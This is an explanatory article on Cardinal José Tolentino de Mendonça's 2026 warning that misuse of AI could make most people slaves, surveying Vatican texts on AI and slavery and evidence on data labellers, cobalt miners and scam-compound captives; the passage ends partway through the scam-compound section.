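# Cardinal Tolentino de Mendonça's warning that misuse of AI could make most people slaves

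## The April 2026 warning and the cardinal who gave it

José Tolentino de Mendonça is a Portuguese cardinal, poet and biblical scholar. He heads the Dicastery for Culture and Education, the Vatican department responsible for Catholic schools and universities and for the Church's relations with the arts. In April 2026 he told Portuguese journalists in Rome that misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) risks creating a new civilization in which most people would be slaves. By then, most of the public understood AI to mean programs that write, draw and hold conversations, and that increasingly carry out whole tasks for their users. His warning was about what people might do with AI, whereas popular stories about AI and slavery tend to show machines as the masters.

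The wording above is a paraphrase, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single term because the cardinal's exact Portuguese words remain unconfirmed. The day, the host of the meeting and the question he was answering are also unconfirmed. The Holy See Press Office's *Notice of Press Conference* (2026) lists him among the speakers on 27 April, when he was to present the Vatican's pavilion at the Venice Biennale alongside its curators, but nothing links the remark to that occasion. Portuguese outlets reported other comments he made about culture and the vulnerable on 20 April, but it is unclear whether he made them at the meeting where he gave the warning.

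The cardinal gave his warning in April, before Pope Leo XIV published, on 21 May, *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter to the whole Church) on AI and the human person. The cardinal was therefore not explaining a text that his listeners could already read.

### The speaker and his office

Tolentino was born in Madeira in December 1965. INFOVATICANA's *Cardenal José Tolentino de Mendonça* gives the town as Funchal, while the Spanish newspaper *El País*, in an introduction carried by Ground News' *Vatican Enters the Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives Machico and adds that he grew up in Angola. He studied theology and scripture. According to Academia das Ciências de Lisboa's *José Tolentino de Mendonça*, he graduated from the Portuguese Catholic University in 1989, took a master's degree at the Pontifical Biblical Institute in 1992 and completed a doctorate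 in biblical theology in 2004. He later ran the Pontifical Portuguese College in Rome and taught in Portugal and Brazil. He has also written poems, plays, translations and newspaper columns, and his poetry has won prizes in Portugal.

His training is in texts rather than computing or economics, and it shows in how he talks about AI. He asks what a story is, or what happens when one person meets another. He says much less about wages, chips or market shares. This matters for interpreting a word like "slaves", because its most literal readings are economic and legal.

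He has been prefect, or head, of the dicastery since September 2022. El Fani, in *How does the Church relate to art today?*, likens the post to that of a minister of culture and credits him with the idea for Conciliazione 5, a space for contemporary artists that the Church opened in 2025. The comparison leaves out his responsibility for education, which connects him with Catholic universities around the world. An art triennial of Catholic universities combines both parts of the job. Its first edition, on the theme of empathy, takes in seven cities from Rio de Janeiro to Luanda. In announcing it, the Holy See Press Office quoted the encyclical's passage on AI systems that can simulate empathy but do not understand what they produce.

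His remark to journalists nonetheless carries little formal weight. Cardinals advise the pope and, until they turn 80, vote for the next one, but a cardinal's opinion in conversation does not bind Catholics or commit the Vatican to a policy. Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that Tolentino co-signed, in an audience and ordered its publication (Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education, 2025), but an answer to a reporter needs no such approval. The April warning is best taken as the view of a well-placed individual who presumably chose a strong image knowing that reporters would repeat it.

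### His other statements on AI

Tolentino's interest in the subject predates the current chatbots. In a 2018 column, he wrote about questions that machines cannot answer.

The statement closest in tone to the April warning dates from 26 May 2023, when he closed the Portuguese Catholic University's 55th anniversary celebrations with a lecture in Lisbon on spiritual resources. Agência Ecclesia (2023), a Portuguese Catholic news agency, reported him as saying that only an "integral anthropology" can defend humanity from the dictatorship of algorithms. In Catholic usage, an integral anthropology considers a person's body, mind, spirit and relationships together, whereas an algorithm works on whatever it can measure. The agency put only "integral anthropology" in quotation marks, so the phrase about dictatorship may be partly the reporter's. The cardinal sounded more uncertain than prophetic,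 saying "We are in the eye of a storm" and would have to find a balance not yet clearly in view. He evidently thought the theme worth taking abroad, since *Discursos do Cardeal José Tolentino de Mendonça*, a set of speeches printed for the 75th anniversary of a theology faculty in São Paulo, includes a text that appears to have the same title.

Despite the danger of a dictatorship of algorithms, he argued for engaging with AI the same year, when he opened a conference on the future of Catholic universities in the age of AI. Catholic News Service's *Catholic universities must engage with AI's development, cardinal says* summarises his message that universities must not recoil from the daunting risks and should take an active part in developing the technology ethically. This makes the condition in the April warning easier to believe, because someone who thought AI enslaves people by its nature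 would be unlikely to ask universities to help build it.

His next reported statements came weeks after the warning, on 21 May 2026, at a conference in Rome called "Preserving Human Voices and Faces". *Vatican warns that AI ‘deepfakes’ threaten the human experience* (Adibuah, 2026) reports that he criticised deepfakes (synthetic recordings or images that imitate a real person) as a threat to human encounter and said that AI can "have painful consequences on the destiny of individuals". This is the clearest case of misuse in his public statements, because the software works as intended and the harm comes from someone using it against a victim. But deepfakes harm individuals rather than most people, and the harm falls short of slavery.

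Eight days later *El País* published an interview in which he said that AI lacks flesh. The word has theological meaning for a biblical scholar, since the Gospel of John describes the incarnation as the Word becoming flesh. His remark is also a claim about AI itself, which would hold even if nobody misused it. The newspaper's introduction noted how naturally he moves between AI, art and literature. Ground News, which groups coverage by topic, listed the interview alongside a Finnish article that described hatred of AI as a growing popular movement with spiritual leadership from the Vatican. That description fits the cardinal badly, given what he had asked of the universities.

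The fullest record of his thinking is a text he wrote for a panel called "A World that Advances Faster than its Values" at Book 2.0, a gathering in Lisbon, on 16 September 2026. He was too hoarse to deliver it and asked the presenter, Silvia Alberto, to read it for him. According to *Tolentino alerta que inteligência artificial pode fazer esquecer o valor humano* (2026), a Lusa news agency report published by Comunidade Cultura e Arte, he granted that AI can produce images, dialogue and entire narratives faster than any human ever will, but denied that the results are directly comparable to a poem or a story. He argued that a simulation may be mistaken for testimony but is not testimony, because nobody lived through what it tells. The danger he named is that people, under pressure from efficiency and "algorithmic homogenization", may forget that a story has value because someone lived and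 suffered it before telling it.

As a remedy, he proposed the culture of the book, which he called "an authentic natural barrier" against this forgetting, since every book is a reminder that a story begins with one human being looking at another. He wanted culture to be a place where people interpret and humanise change rather than merely undergo it. He complained of a "listening deficit" in a society flooded with words and called for an inner slowing down. He also wanted culture to reach people who rarely have access to it, through neighbourhood libraries and through art in hospitals and prisons. He quoted the new encyclical's argument that the choice is between technology that replaces human responsibility and technology that serves it, not between progress and backwardness.

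Tolentino expresses two fears in these statements. The older one is of being governed by calculation, which appears as dictatorship in 2023 and as homogenization in 2026. The other is that imitation will crowd out contact between people, which is his objection to both deepfakes and machine-made stories. None of these speeches is about slavery, and Comunidade Cultura e Arte's long account of the September text does not mention it. The closest idea is the dictatorship of algorithms, since slaves and a dictator's subjects both live under a power they cannot remove. But a slave has an owner, and the 2023 phrase does not specify who owns or commands the algorithms.

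So the April remark differs somewhat from his other statements. It is unclear from them whether the remark was a considered escalation or a vivid phrase that he used once in conversation. He does not explain, there or elsewhere, how misuse of AI would lead to mass slavery.

### What the warning asserts

Even in paraphrase, the warning has three parts that can be true or false separately.

The warning is conditional on misuse, which usually means harm that people cause by using a working AI system for bad ends. This condition implies that AI can also be used well, and it places responsibility with human beings. Under this definition, the warning does not cover the possibility that people lose their freedom through ordinary, lawful, well-meant use of AI, or because a system pursues aims that nobody intended.

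The outcome he warned of is slavery, which in law is the condition of a person over whom others exercise the powers of ownership. In everyday Portuguese and English, people also call themselves slaves to work or to a habit, though no one owns them. The cardinal was speaking informally with reporters and could have meant either sense, or something in between.

The warning also concerns most people, which means more than four billion in a world of over eight billion. Evidence that AI has worsened the lives of some millions would be serious but would fall far short of showing harm on that scale. The talk of a new civilization makes the claim even harder to support, because it suggests a settled order of society rather than a crime that persists at its edges. However, the cardinal spoke of a risk and did not predict that this will happen, so the absence of mass slavery in 2026 does not refute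 him.

"Slaves" can bear at least four senses here, and the evidence for each is different:

1. Forced labour: people work under threat of a penalty, without having offered themselves voluntarily.
2. Subjection to the owners of AI: a few people control systems that everyone else relies on, and can interfere in others' lives at will.
3. Loss of economic power: machines do the work, and people lose the income and bargaining strength that came from being needed.
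4. Dependence of mind: people hand over judgement and companionship to machines until they can no longer manage without them.

This list is not the cardinal's, and his other statements support some items more than others. Dependence of mind is closest to the September text, in which he worries about what people will forget. Subjection has some support in his remarks on the dictatorship of algorithms, if someone is directing the algorithms. Forced labour and lost bargaining power are the most concrete senses of "slave", but neither is prominent in his reported statements about AI.

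## Slavery in the Vatican's documents on AI

Fifteen months before he spoke to the Portuguese journalists, Tolentino was one of four signatories of a Vatican note that describes humanity as enslaved. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), dated 28 January, discusses how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence in 117 numbered paragraphs. Tolentino and Bishop Paul Tighe signed for the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández and Monsignor Armando Matteo signed for the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the department that guards Catholic teaching. Tolentino's signature makes him answerable for the whole note, but it does not show that he drafted any particular sentence.

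### Enslaved to efficiency and to human work

The word "enslaved" appears twice in the note, in paragraphs 68 and 105. Neither passage describes a person or company owning people.

In paragraph 68, the signatories observe that AI is already eliminating some jobs. If employers use it to replace workers rather than assist them, they warn, a few people will gain while many become poorer. As AI grows more powerful, human labour itself may lose its economic value. The signatories call this the logical consequence of the "technocratic paradigm", Pope Francis's name for the habit of treating every problem as one that technology alone can solve. They say it leads to "a world of humanity enslaved to efficiency", where people have become a cost to cut. In paragraph 54, they object that people who think this way often set dignity and fraternity aside in the name of efficiency.

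This is an odd picture of slavery, because a slave owner wants the slave's labour, while the people in paragraph 68 are in trouble because nobody wants theirs any more. They resemble slaves in that others value them only for their output. The signatories reply that human lives have a worth independent of economic output, a claim about dignity that would hold whatever happened to jobs. Paragraph 67 is closer to ordinary bondage, since it describes workers who must keep pace with machines and do rigid, repetitive tasks under automated surveillance, but the signatories do not mention slavery there.

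Paragraph 105 warns against worshipping AI. The psalmist mocked idols for having mouths that could not speak. AI can speak, or appears to, so the signatories think it may prove more seductive than those idols. But human beings built it and trained it on human work. Anyone who turns to it as a greater being with whom to share existence and responsibilities is therefore worshipping a human product. Humanity then worships itself and "becomes enslaved to its own work".

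A footnote reproduced in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) cites a passage from the 1987 encyclical *Sollicitudo rei socialis*, in which John Paul II wrote that an excess of material goods easily makes people slaves of possession. This use of the word "slaves" would seem natural to a biblical scholar. It is far older than the encyclical, since in John's Gospel everyone who sins is a slave to sin.

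The note also says a good deal about people's power over others, again without using the word slavery. In paragraph 53 the signatories object that a few powerful companies control the main applications of AI. No individual can oversee the huge datasets involved, they argue, so nobody is clearly accountable, and someone could manipulate the systems for private gain or to steer public opinion. They quote Francis on "forms of control as subtle as they are invasive". In paragraph 64 they worry that large corporations might keep all the value AI creates, leaving none for the businesses that use it. They add in paragraph 90 that personal data can amount to power over the person it describes, and in paragraph 93 they rule out surveillance that benefits a few at the expense of the many.

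On misuse, the note is close to what Tolentino told the journalists. Paragraph 102 says that the theoretical dangers of AI deserve attention but are less urgent than the ways malicious people might misuse it. The reason given is that AI extends human power, and past atrocities give an idea of what people do with power. Paragraph 73 uses "misuse" more broadly, applying it to medicine in which a machine replaces the relationship between patient and carer, even though nobody involved need intend any harm. If Tolentino had that wider sense in mind in April, his warning covers much more than crime.

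### The newly enslaved in *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* discusses slavery in a more literal sense, in a section headed "Breaking the chains of new forms of slavery". Leo XIV signed the document on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it on 25 May. *New Forms of Slavery in the World of AI*, a reflection from GAHTS, an association of human-trafficking scholars, says that people who followed the press coverage may not have heard of this section.

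The section on slavery in Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* is in a chapter on truth, work and freedom, under a heading about protecting freedom against dependence and commodification. It comes straight after a part on dependencies and social control. This order suggests that he regards slavery as the extreme end of a range of unfreedom that begins with much milder forms.

Most of the people Pope Leo counts as newly enslaved are workers whom AI users never see. *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war* lists those condemned to label data, train models and moderate content, and those who extract rare minerals for electronic devices. Labelling means attaching descriptions to images or text so that a model can learn from them, and moderation often means looking at violent or abusive material so that other people don't have to. Hattrup (2026), in *The apology and thank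 you in 'Magnifica Humanitas' (full quotes)*, adds the victims whom recruiters find online.

These cases involve AI in different ways. The labeller and the miner supply something the industry needs, so they would suffer even if everyone used the finished product for good purposes. The recruiter uses AI to commit a crime, which is misuse in the plain sense. The master is also much easier to identify in the recruiter's case. A miner may work for a local boss who sells to a trader who sells to a manufacturer, and press accounts of the section identify the victims far more precisely than the people who hold them.

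In an interview for McKeown's (2026) *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?*, the Catholic theologian Léocadie Lushombo called the inclusion of digital workers "prophetic" and urged people to care about knowing how their use of AI products affects others. That places some responsibility on ordinary customers. The next section examines the evidence on how far these workers' conditions justify the word "slavery".

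Leo's concern with power extends beyond this section. In paragraph 5 he writes that innovation was once directed by states but is now directed by private, often transnational, actors with more resources than many governments. He quotes Francis's warning that modern technologies give those with the knowledge and the money "an impressive dominance over the whole of humanity", but he does not call the people they dominate slaves. The passage reads more like *Antiqua et nova*'s complaint about a few companies, on a larger scale.

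### Why a letter on AI contains an apology for slavery

In paragraph 176, which Hattrup gives in full, Leo XIV asks pardon in the name of the Church. He concedes that nobody can judge the past as though today's moral criteria had always been available, but says the Church cannot deny or play down its delay in denouncing slavery. Many Christians, and even Church institutions, had slaves in antiquity and the Middle Ages. In the early modern period the papacy, at the request of sovereigns, intervened several times to regulate and legitimise subjugation, including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels". A formal, absolute and universal condemnation came only in the nineteenth century, under Leo XIII. Leo XIV writes that the Church took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery is wholly incompatible with human dignity, and he calls this "a wound in Christian memory".

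Daily Sabah's *Pope Leo apologizes for Vatican's role in legitimizing slavery* connects the interventions with fifteenth-century papal bulls, or formal decrees. Several of these favoured the kings of Portugal, so the history is especially relevant to a Portuguese cardinal and the reporters he was talking to. The Black Catholic Messenger dates the full condemnation to *In plurimis*, Leo XIII's 1888 encyclical to the bishops of Brazil. It came late, in the same month that Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery.

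John Paul II had already asked forgiveness for Christians' part in the slave trade, in Cameroon in 1985 and on the Senegalese island of Gorée in 1992. Leo goes further by naming what the papacy itself did. The Irish Examiner's *Pope makes historic apology for Holy See's own role in legitimising slavery* notes that Leo's family history includes both enslaved people and slave owners.

Leo included the apology in his encyclical on AI because he thinks the delay holds a lesson. Anna Rowlands, a professor of Catholic social thought at Durham University who took part in the encyclical's presentation, discussed the apology with reporters. According to the National Catholic Reporter, she took Leo to mean that no future pope should have to apologise for this generation's failure to recognise new forms of slavery and colonialism. CAPP-USA, an American organisation that promotes Catholic social teaching,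 also argues that the apology belongs in the encyclical.

The argument is that an institution that lived alongside slavery for eighteen centuries without fully condemning it has reason to distrust its own sense that nothing comparable is happening now. This is stronger than a simple comparison between a slave ship and a content-moderation office, which would be hard to sustain. It is a reason to examine the new cases closely, but it cannot settle whether any of them is slavery, because people who failed to recognize a wrong in the past may also overcompensate and see it where it is absent.

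### Colonialism, Bernanos and Czerny

Leo XIV (2026) returned to the theme on 21 August in *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, delivered to Catholic politicians at the Vatican. He warned that AI may make poorer nations increasingly reliant on wealthier ones, and urged vigilance "lest innovation become another vehicle for ideological or economic colonialism". He referred his audience to paragraphs 178 and 179 of the encyclical, which come shortly after the apology. The warning here is about the subjection of countries. A nation can depend on foreign technology while its citizens remain free in law, so colonialism is a looser form of subjection than slavery, though the two have long been linked.

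He also described "a subtle form of domination" within societies. It occurs when algorithms decide who is visible, when platforms shape public debate without accountability, and when employers (whom he did not explicitly mention) subordinate workers' dignity to the optimisation of systems. He did not use the word "slavery" in the speech. Because he was addressing legislators, he asked for independent oversight and robust legal frameworks, remedies that depend on governments still being able to restrain the technology's owners. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, cites Christopher Hale, who runs a newsletter about the pope, as saying that the speech restated the encyclical for people who would never read 200 pages, and the speech's paragraph references support this.

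Leo spoke next at the Élysée Palace in Paris on 25 September, where he told President Macron and assembled diplomats that people risked losing their humanity amid a "paradise of machines". Fortune's *Pope Leo warns humanity risks losing itself in a 'paradise of machines'* (2026) reports that he described these machines as "invading and conditioning our daily lives" and called for education in ethical discernment. Marques (2026), in *Papa alerta para perigos da Inteligência Artificial*, identifies "paradise of machines" as a reference to *France Against the Robots*, a 1947 essay by the French Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos. Leo contrasted this paradise with a French civilization that had worked for centuries to form free individuals, fully responsible for their actions.

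Bernanos was a polemicist, and the essay is fiercer than the speech. Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation, quotes its description of modern civilization as "a universal conspiracy to destroy the inner life". *Antiqua et nova*, which Tolentino co-signed, also quotes Bernanos in paragraph 112, saying that the danger lies less in the number of machines than in the growing number of people "accustomed from their childhood to desire only what machines can give". In this tradition, people lose their freedom by coming to want the wrong things, so they need no overseer and may be perfectly content. Of all the ideas in these documents, this is the closest to what Tolentino said in September about forgetting the value of a human story.

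Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development and presides over its commission on AI, has used the word "slavery" again. According to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of 'new forms of slavery' in AI age*, he gave an address at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome on 23 November titled "Breaking the Chains of New Forms of Slavery in the Age of AI", which repeats the encyclical's heading almost word for word. The remarks Catholic Culture highlights are about forming young people in love for truth, intellectual humility and a desire for peace. This makes sense as a response to bad habits of mind. It would do less for a miner, whose trouble has other causes, unless those young people grow up to be buyers, employers and lawmakers.

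### What the April remark shares with these texts

Every part of Tolentino's warning is familiar from Vatican writing. His "new civilization" has a counterpart in what Leo told the legislators, that humanity can raise a new Tower of Babel or build a civilization in which technology serves everyone. Leo called the second "the civilization of love", a phrase he took from Paul VI, and a civilization of slaves would be its opposite. Tolentino's condition about misuse agrees with paragraph 102 of *Antiqua et nova* and with paragraph 4 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where Leo writes that tools can do harm when people do not direct them to the good. In paragraph 9, however, Leo adds that technology is in practice not neutral.

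None of the passages above describes most people as enslaved to other people. The two sentences in *Antiqua et nova* concern all of humanity, but they describe enslavement to efficiency or to the things humanity has made. The encyclical's section on slavery describes more concrete bondage, but the enslaved are particular groups of workers and trafficked people. Leo does speak of the majority in paragraph 6, but as onlookers who wait, watch from a distance and hope that all will go well while some compete over the future of technology and others reflect on it.

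The nearest match comes from a commentator, the Institut Jacques Delors (2026), a European think tank. Its summary of the encyclical's political warnings includes the massive exploitation of humanity by the few powers that possess AI. This matches the scale of the April remark and involves a human master, but it is the institute's summary of a long text, and exploitation is a weaker word than slavery.

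So Tolentino seems to have combined the breadth of one way of speaking with the harsher noun of another, and the combination is his own unless it came from the reporter who paraphrased him. The published texts also tend to say what people are enslaved *to*, while his remark, as reported, does not. He spoke only weeks before the encyclical was signed. He may well have known what was coming, since he headed a department that had helped to produce the previous Vatican text on AI, but no public statement confirms this.

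### Objections to the word

Some critics question the Church's right to use such language at all. IBTimes UK's *Vatican Slavery Apology From Pope Leo XIV Acknowledges Historic Complicity* reports muted opposition to the apology. Conservative critics fear that it weakens the authority of earlier papal teaching. Some Black Catholic groups want the Church to go further, with reparative charity, research into restitution and full revocation of the fifteenth-century bulls.

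Leo anticipated the conservative worry. He presents the change as growth in the Church's understanding of truths it already held, and maintains that the Church affirmed the dignity of every human being throughout. This defends the principle but leaves the popes who failed to apply it open to criticism. His plea against judging the past by later standards is also weaker than it looks, because Paul III had condemned the enslavement of the peoples of the Americas in 1537. At least some of the relevant moral criteria were therefore available in Rome more than three centuries before *In plurimis*.

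Tolentino was involved in a partial answer to the demand for revocation. In March 2023 his department and Czerny's jointly repudiated the "doctrine of discovery", the colonial-era theory that European powers could claim indigenous peoples' lands. Defenders of the doctrine had based it on the same group of bulls, which the statement did not formally revoke. Rowlands's explanation of the apology answers the charge of hypocrisy reasonably well, since a body that admits its own complicity can warn others without pretending to be innocent. The explanation does not address the demand for restitution.

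Another objection is that the word "slavery" is used too broadly. The legal definition requires an owner, so by that definition nobody can be a slave to efficiency, and a data labeller who can resign is not a slave, however bad the pay. Using the same word for these cases and for literal slavery risks making the worst cases sound like a figure of speech, and it may be unfair to people whose ancestors were bought and sold.

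The objection is fairly easy to answer for the sentences in *Antiqua et nova*. They follow a scriptural usage that readers are unlikely to mistake for a legal finding, and they specify what people are enslaved to. The encyclical is harder to defend because Leo discusses data workers and miners in the same section as the transatlantic slave trade, which invites the comparison. Lushombo would presumably answer that people must learn what these workers endure before deciding that "slavery" is too strong a word. That is fair, but whether the word applies then depends on facts about coercion, namely whether the workers can leave and what happens to them if they try.

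## Forced labour and the workers AI depends on

The legal definition of slavery comes from the Slavery Convention of 1926 and is based on ownership. The text, reproduced in the US State Department's *Treaty Series No. 778*, refers to "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The phrase "any or all" matters because no state now recognises legal title to a human being. A master who buys, sells or lends out a person is using an owner's powers even if no court would uphold the sale. According to the United Nations' *Slavery Convention*, a legal note on the treaty, the definition reappears in substance in a supplementary convention of 1956 and in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court.

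Forced labour does not require anyone to own the worker. The 1930 Forced Labour Convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO) covers work only if someone exacts it "under the menace of any penalty" and the worker has not volunteered for it. The 1926 treaty had already distinguished forced labour from slavery in its preamble, which refers to preventing forced labour from developing into "conditions analogous to slavery".

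Exploitation is an even looser term. An employer can exploit people who applied for the job and are free to resign, by paying them badly or exposing them to harm.

Statisticians interpret "menace" broadly, which makes the line between exploitation and forced labour less obvious than it looks. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2025), a methodology report by the ILO, the anti-slavery organisation Walk Free and the UN's migration agency (IOM), sets out the tests. Coercion includes withholding wages or passports, manipulating a debt, and threatening to dismiss or deport someone. Work can be involuntary because the employer lied about the job, demands overtime workers didn't agree to, or exposes them to hazards they didn't accept. Someone working in an ordinary, unlocked office could therefore be in forced labour.

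### How many people are in forced labour

The latest global figures are for 2021. Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day and another 22 million were in forced marriage. It counts all 49.6 million as being in "modern slavery", a broader term than slavery as defined in 1926. The UN Development Programme's *Business Case for Action* (May 2026) still used the forced labour figure and put the yearly illegal profits from these abuses at $236 billion.

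The estimate is based mainly on household surveys. Between 2017 and 2020, interviewers from the polling company Gallup questioned 77,914 people in 68 countries about themselves and their immediate families, for a total sample of 628,598 people. An adult counted as a victim of forced labour exploitation only if the answers showed both involuntary work and a penalty within the previous five years. ILO, Walk Free and IOM explain that forced labour is too rare for a survey about a single day to find enough cases. The statisticians therefore multiplied the five-year count by the average share of that time victims spent in forced labour. For example, if five people spent an average of three of the five years in forced labour, three would be in it on a typical day.

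The rest of the count is less direct. A statistical model filled in the countries without surveys. For forced sexual exploitation and for children, the team used ratios from trafficking victims' case records, and for labour imposed by governments it relied on documents. Interviewers also avoided dangerous areas and did not sample people living in institutions. A captive in a guarded compound, or a miner in a war zone, would probably be counted only if a relative elsewhere happened to be interviewed.

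Earlier ILO estimates were much lower, at 12.3 million in 2005 and 20.9 million in 2012, but they used a different method based on reported cases, so the rise may not be real. The 2021 figure doesn't cover the current AI boom, because the interviews ended before ChatGPT existed.

### People who label data and moderate content

Much of the recent evidence on data workers comes from Kenya, where *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed 134 of them in December 2025. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Two-thirds had seen graphic material at work, including 60 who saw it daily, and people who saw more of it did not earn more. The survey recruited respondents through a channel run by a workers' collective, which probably attracts people with grievances.

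Members of a content moderators' union co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), which has a similar slant and does not claim to be representative. Most of its 81 respondents had been moderators in Kenya and were out of work when they answered. Of the 63 who described their contracts, 15 had contracts of under three months and seven had none. Fear of reprisal for speaking up was almost as common a complaint as low pay.

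Similar complaints come from other countries. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, draws on consultations in Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. It describes pay of $1.50 to $2 an hour in some cases, and Kenyan contracts timed to expire before workers qualify for benefits. Workers who miss targets may lose wages, forfeit bonuses that make up 50 to 70 per cent of their pay, or have to work unpaid overtime. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told AFP (2025) that labellers must zoom in on the wounds of dead people to outline them for an AI system.

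None of this is slavery under the 1926 definition, since nobody in these accounts buys, sells or holds the workers. Most of it is not forced labour either, because people offer themselves for the work voluntarily. The Pulitzer Center describes how Mindrift, a platform for AI training tasks, celebrated reaching 10,000 members on its chat server, which dismayed a worker who knew there were not enough tasks for them all. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) adds that most data workers come through global platforms as independent "work providers". Such a platform can stop sending tasks, which may be a serious loss, but it can do little to stop someone from quitting.

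An article from United Nations University nevertheless calls data work "digital forced labour", on the grounds that the coercion is more often economic than physical. That stretches the term too far. Poverty can leave people with no decent choice, but the convention requires that somebody threaten a penalty. Without that requirement, a large part of the world's workforce would count as forced labourers, and the term would no longer distinguish the people who most need rescuing.

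But some data workers may well meet both tests. An employer who docks pay to extract overtime that workers never agreed to is using a penalty to obtain involuntary work. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* reports that some contracts describe content moderators as customer service representatives, and the global survey includes a question about being offered one kind of work and made to do another. RESET's *“Magic” AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South* quotes a researcher who knew of workers whose employers told them that seeking psychological or legal help would breach their confidentiality agreements. Migrants are more exposed because losing their job can mean losing the right to stay in the country. After Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a Nigerian who moderated TikTok content in Kenya, was found dead in her apartment, reports suggested that her employer had repeatedly refused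 her leave. According to the development magazine D+C, the subcontractor, Teleperformance, dismissed those claims as false.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022, alleging forced labour and trafficking through deceptive recruitment. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal held that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. It did not decide whether anyone had forced them to work, but a Kenyan court may eventually have to.

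For most data workers, ordinary labour law would help more than anti-slavery law. AFP reported in October 2025 that Kenya had no law on data annotation. In June 2026 the ILO's members adopted a treaty on working conditions in the gig economy, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) called a major step for millions of workers. The treaty will bind only the countries that ratify it.

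### Lushombo's case and the case for the jobs

Léocadie Lushombo, the theologian who called the encyclical's attention to digital workers prophetic, came to the subject through her work on mining. She was born in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and, according to Santa Clara University's *Jesuit School of Theology’s Léocadie Lushombo tapped for Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical*, spent 12 years with aid and development organisations, where her work included evaluating the harm done by mineral extraction.

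In her commentary for the encyclical's launch, Lushombo (2026) argues that AI gives people results so quickly that they never think about whose life made those results possible. She wants users to adopt the victims' perspective and listen to the workers. She quotes the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison's warning that enslaving even one human being puts the world's liberties in peril. Her appeal to users applies whether the workers are legally slaves or merely underpaid, because people who benefit from a product have some reason to find out how others made it.

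The pay figures support her. According to GIZ, contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for tasks supporting ChatGPT's development, while Kenyans doing similar work for the same company earned under $2. Maryknoll Magazine's *World Watch* (2026), published by a Catholic missionary society, gives Kenyan rates as low as 89 cents an hour.

Defenders of the industry would compare these wages with what the same people could earn locally. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that Kanyugi graduated in economics in 2016, found no job in finance, and sold clothes on the street and looked after animals until a friend mentioned vacancies at a labelling company. The $200 to $300 a month that Kenyan data workers most often reported is about twice the legal minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi, which was about 16,000 shillings, or roughly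 $125, from late 2024. Even 89 cents an hour comes to around $190 a month for someone who works 50 hours a week. The national average is also a high standard for comparison, because such averages mostly reflect formal jobs and most Kenyans work informally.

This is a reasonable defence of the jobs, but it has weaknesses. Many data workers have degrees, so an unskilled labourer's minimum wage is a low standard for judging their pay. Platform workers rarely get 50 paid hours a week. The comparison also ignores trauma, for which employers apparently pay nothing extra. The advantage varies by country too. *GENDIS* (2026), an academic project on YouTube comments, reports paying its annotators about $10 to $14 a day in Kenya but only $4.40 in India. Where the pay is better than the alternatives, employers have little need of threats to fill their vacancies, which counts against calling the work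 forced but doesn't make the terms fair.

### Miners

The people who dig for AI's raw materials are generally worse off than those who label its data. Lushombo quotes a Congolese miner who said "We work on our graves", and puts the pay at less than $2 a day. She lists cobalt, nickel, copper, lithium, tungsten and rare earths among the minerals that robotics and AI hardware require. The Congo supplies most of the world's cobalt. Large companies with salaried staff produce most of the Congo's cobalt, but many of the poorest miners dig informally and sell what they find to traders.

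Such a digger is a forced labourer if armed men compel the work, or if a trader lends money and then manipulates the debt so that the digger can never leave. Danger and poverty alone do not meet the definition. If the trader could also hand the digger over to someone else to recover the loan, that would begin to look like slavery under the 1926 definition. Lushombo's evidence covers pay, injury and pollution, and doesn't establish how many miners are in either position.

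D+C reports that women and children work in illegal Congolese cobalt mines, and the encyclical describes children crushing ore. The global estimates count a child as a forced labourer if someone other than the parents applies coercion, or if the parents are themselves in forced labour. They therefore exclude a ten-year-old who digs beside parents who are free to leave, although the work is still hazardous child labour, which international law forbids separately.

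AI's share of the responsibility is hard to work out. Most cobalt goes into batteries for vehicles and phones, so these mines would exist without AI, though data centres add to demand for several other minerals. Courts have been reluctant to hold the buyers liable. In March 2024 a US appeals court dismissed a suit by former child miners and bereaved families against Apple, Microsoft, Google's parent company and others, holding that buying cobalt through a supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the mines. The remaining options are transparency and checks on suppliers, which Walk Free's *Pope Leo adds to growing concerns about modern slavery risks* (2026) highlights among the pope's proposals.

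### Captives in scam compounds

The workers most clearly enslaved are those held by criminal gangs. Since about 2020, gangs in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos have run guarded compounds where workers defraud strangers online, often by feigning romance and then recommending a fake investment. Many of the workers had answered advertisements for ordinary office jobs. The gangs took their passports when they arrived and beat those who refused to work or missed their targets. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates of at least 120,000 people held in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia.

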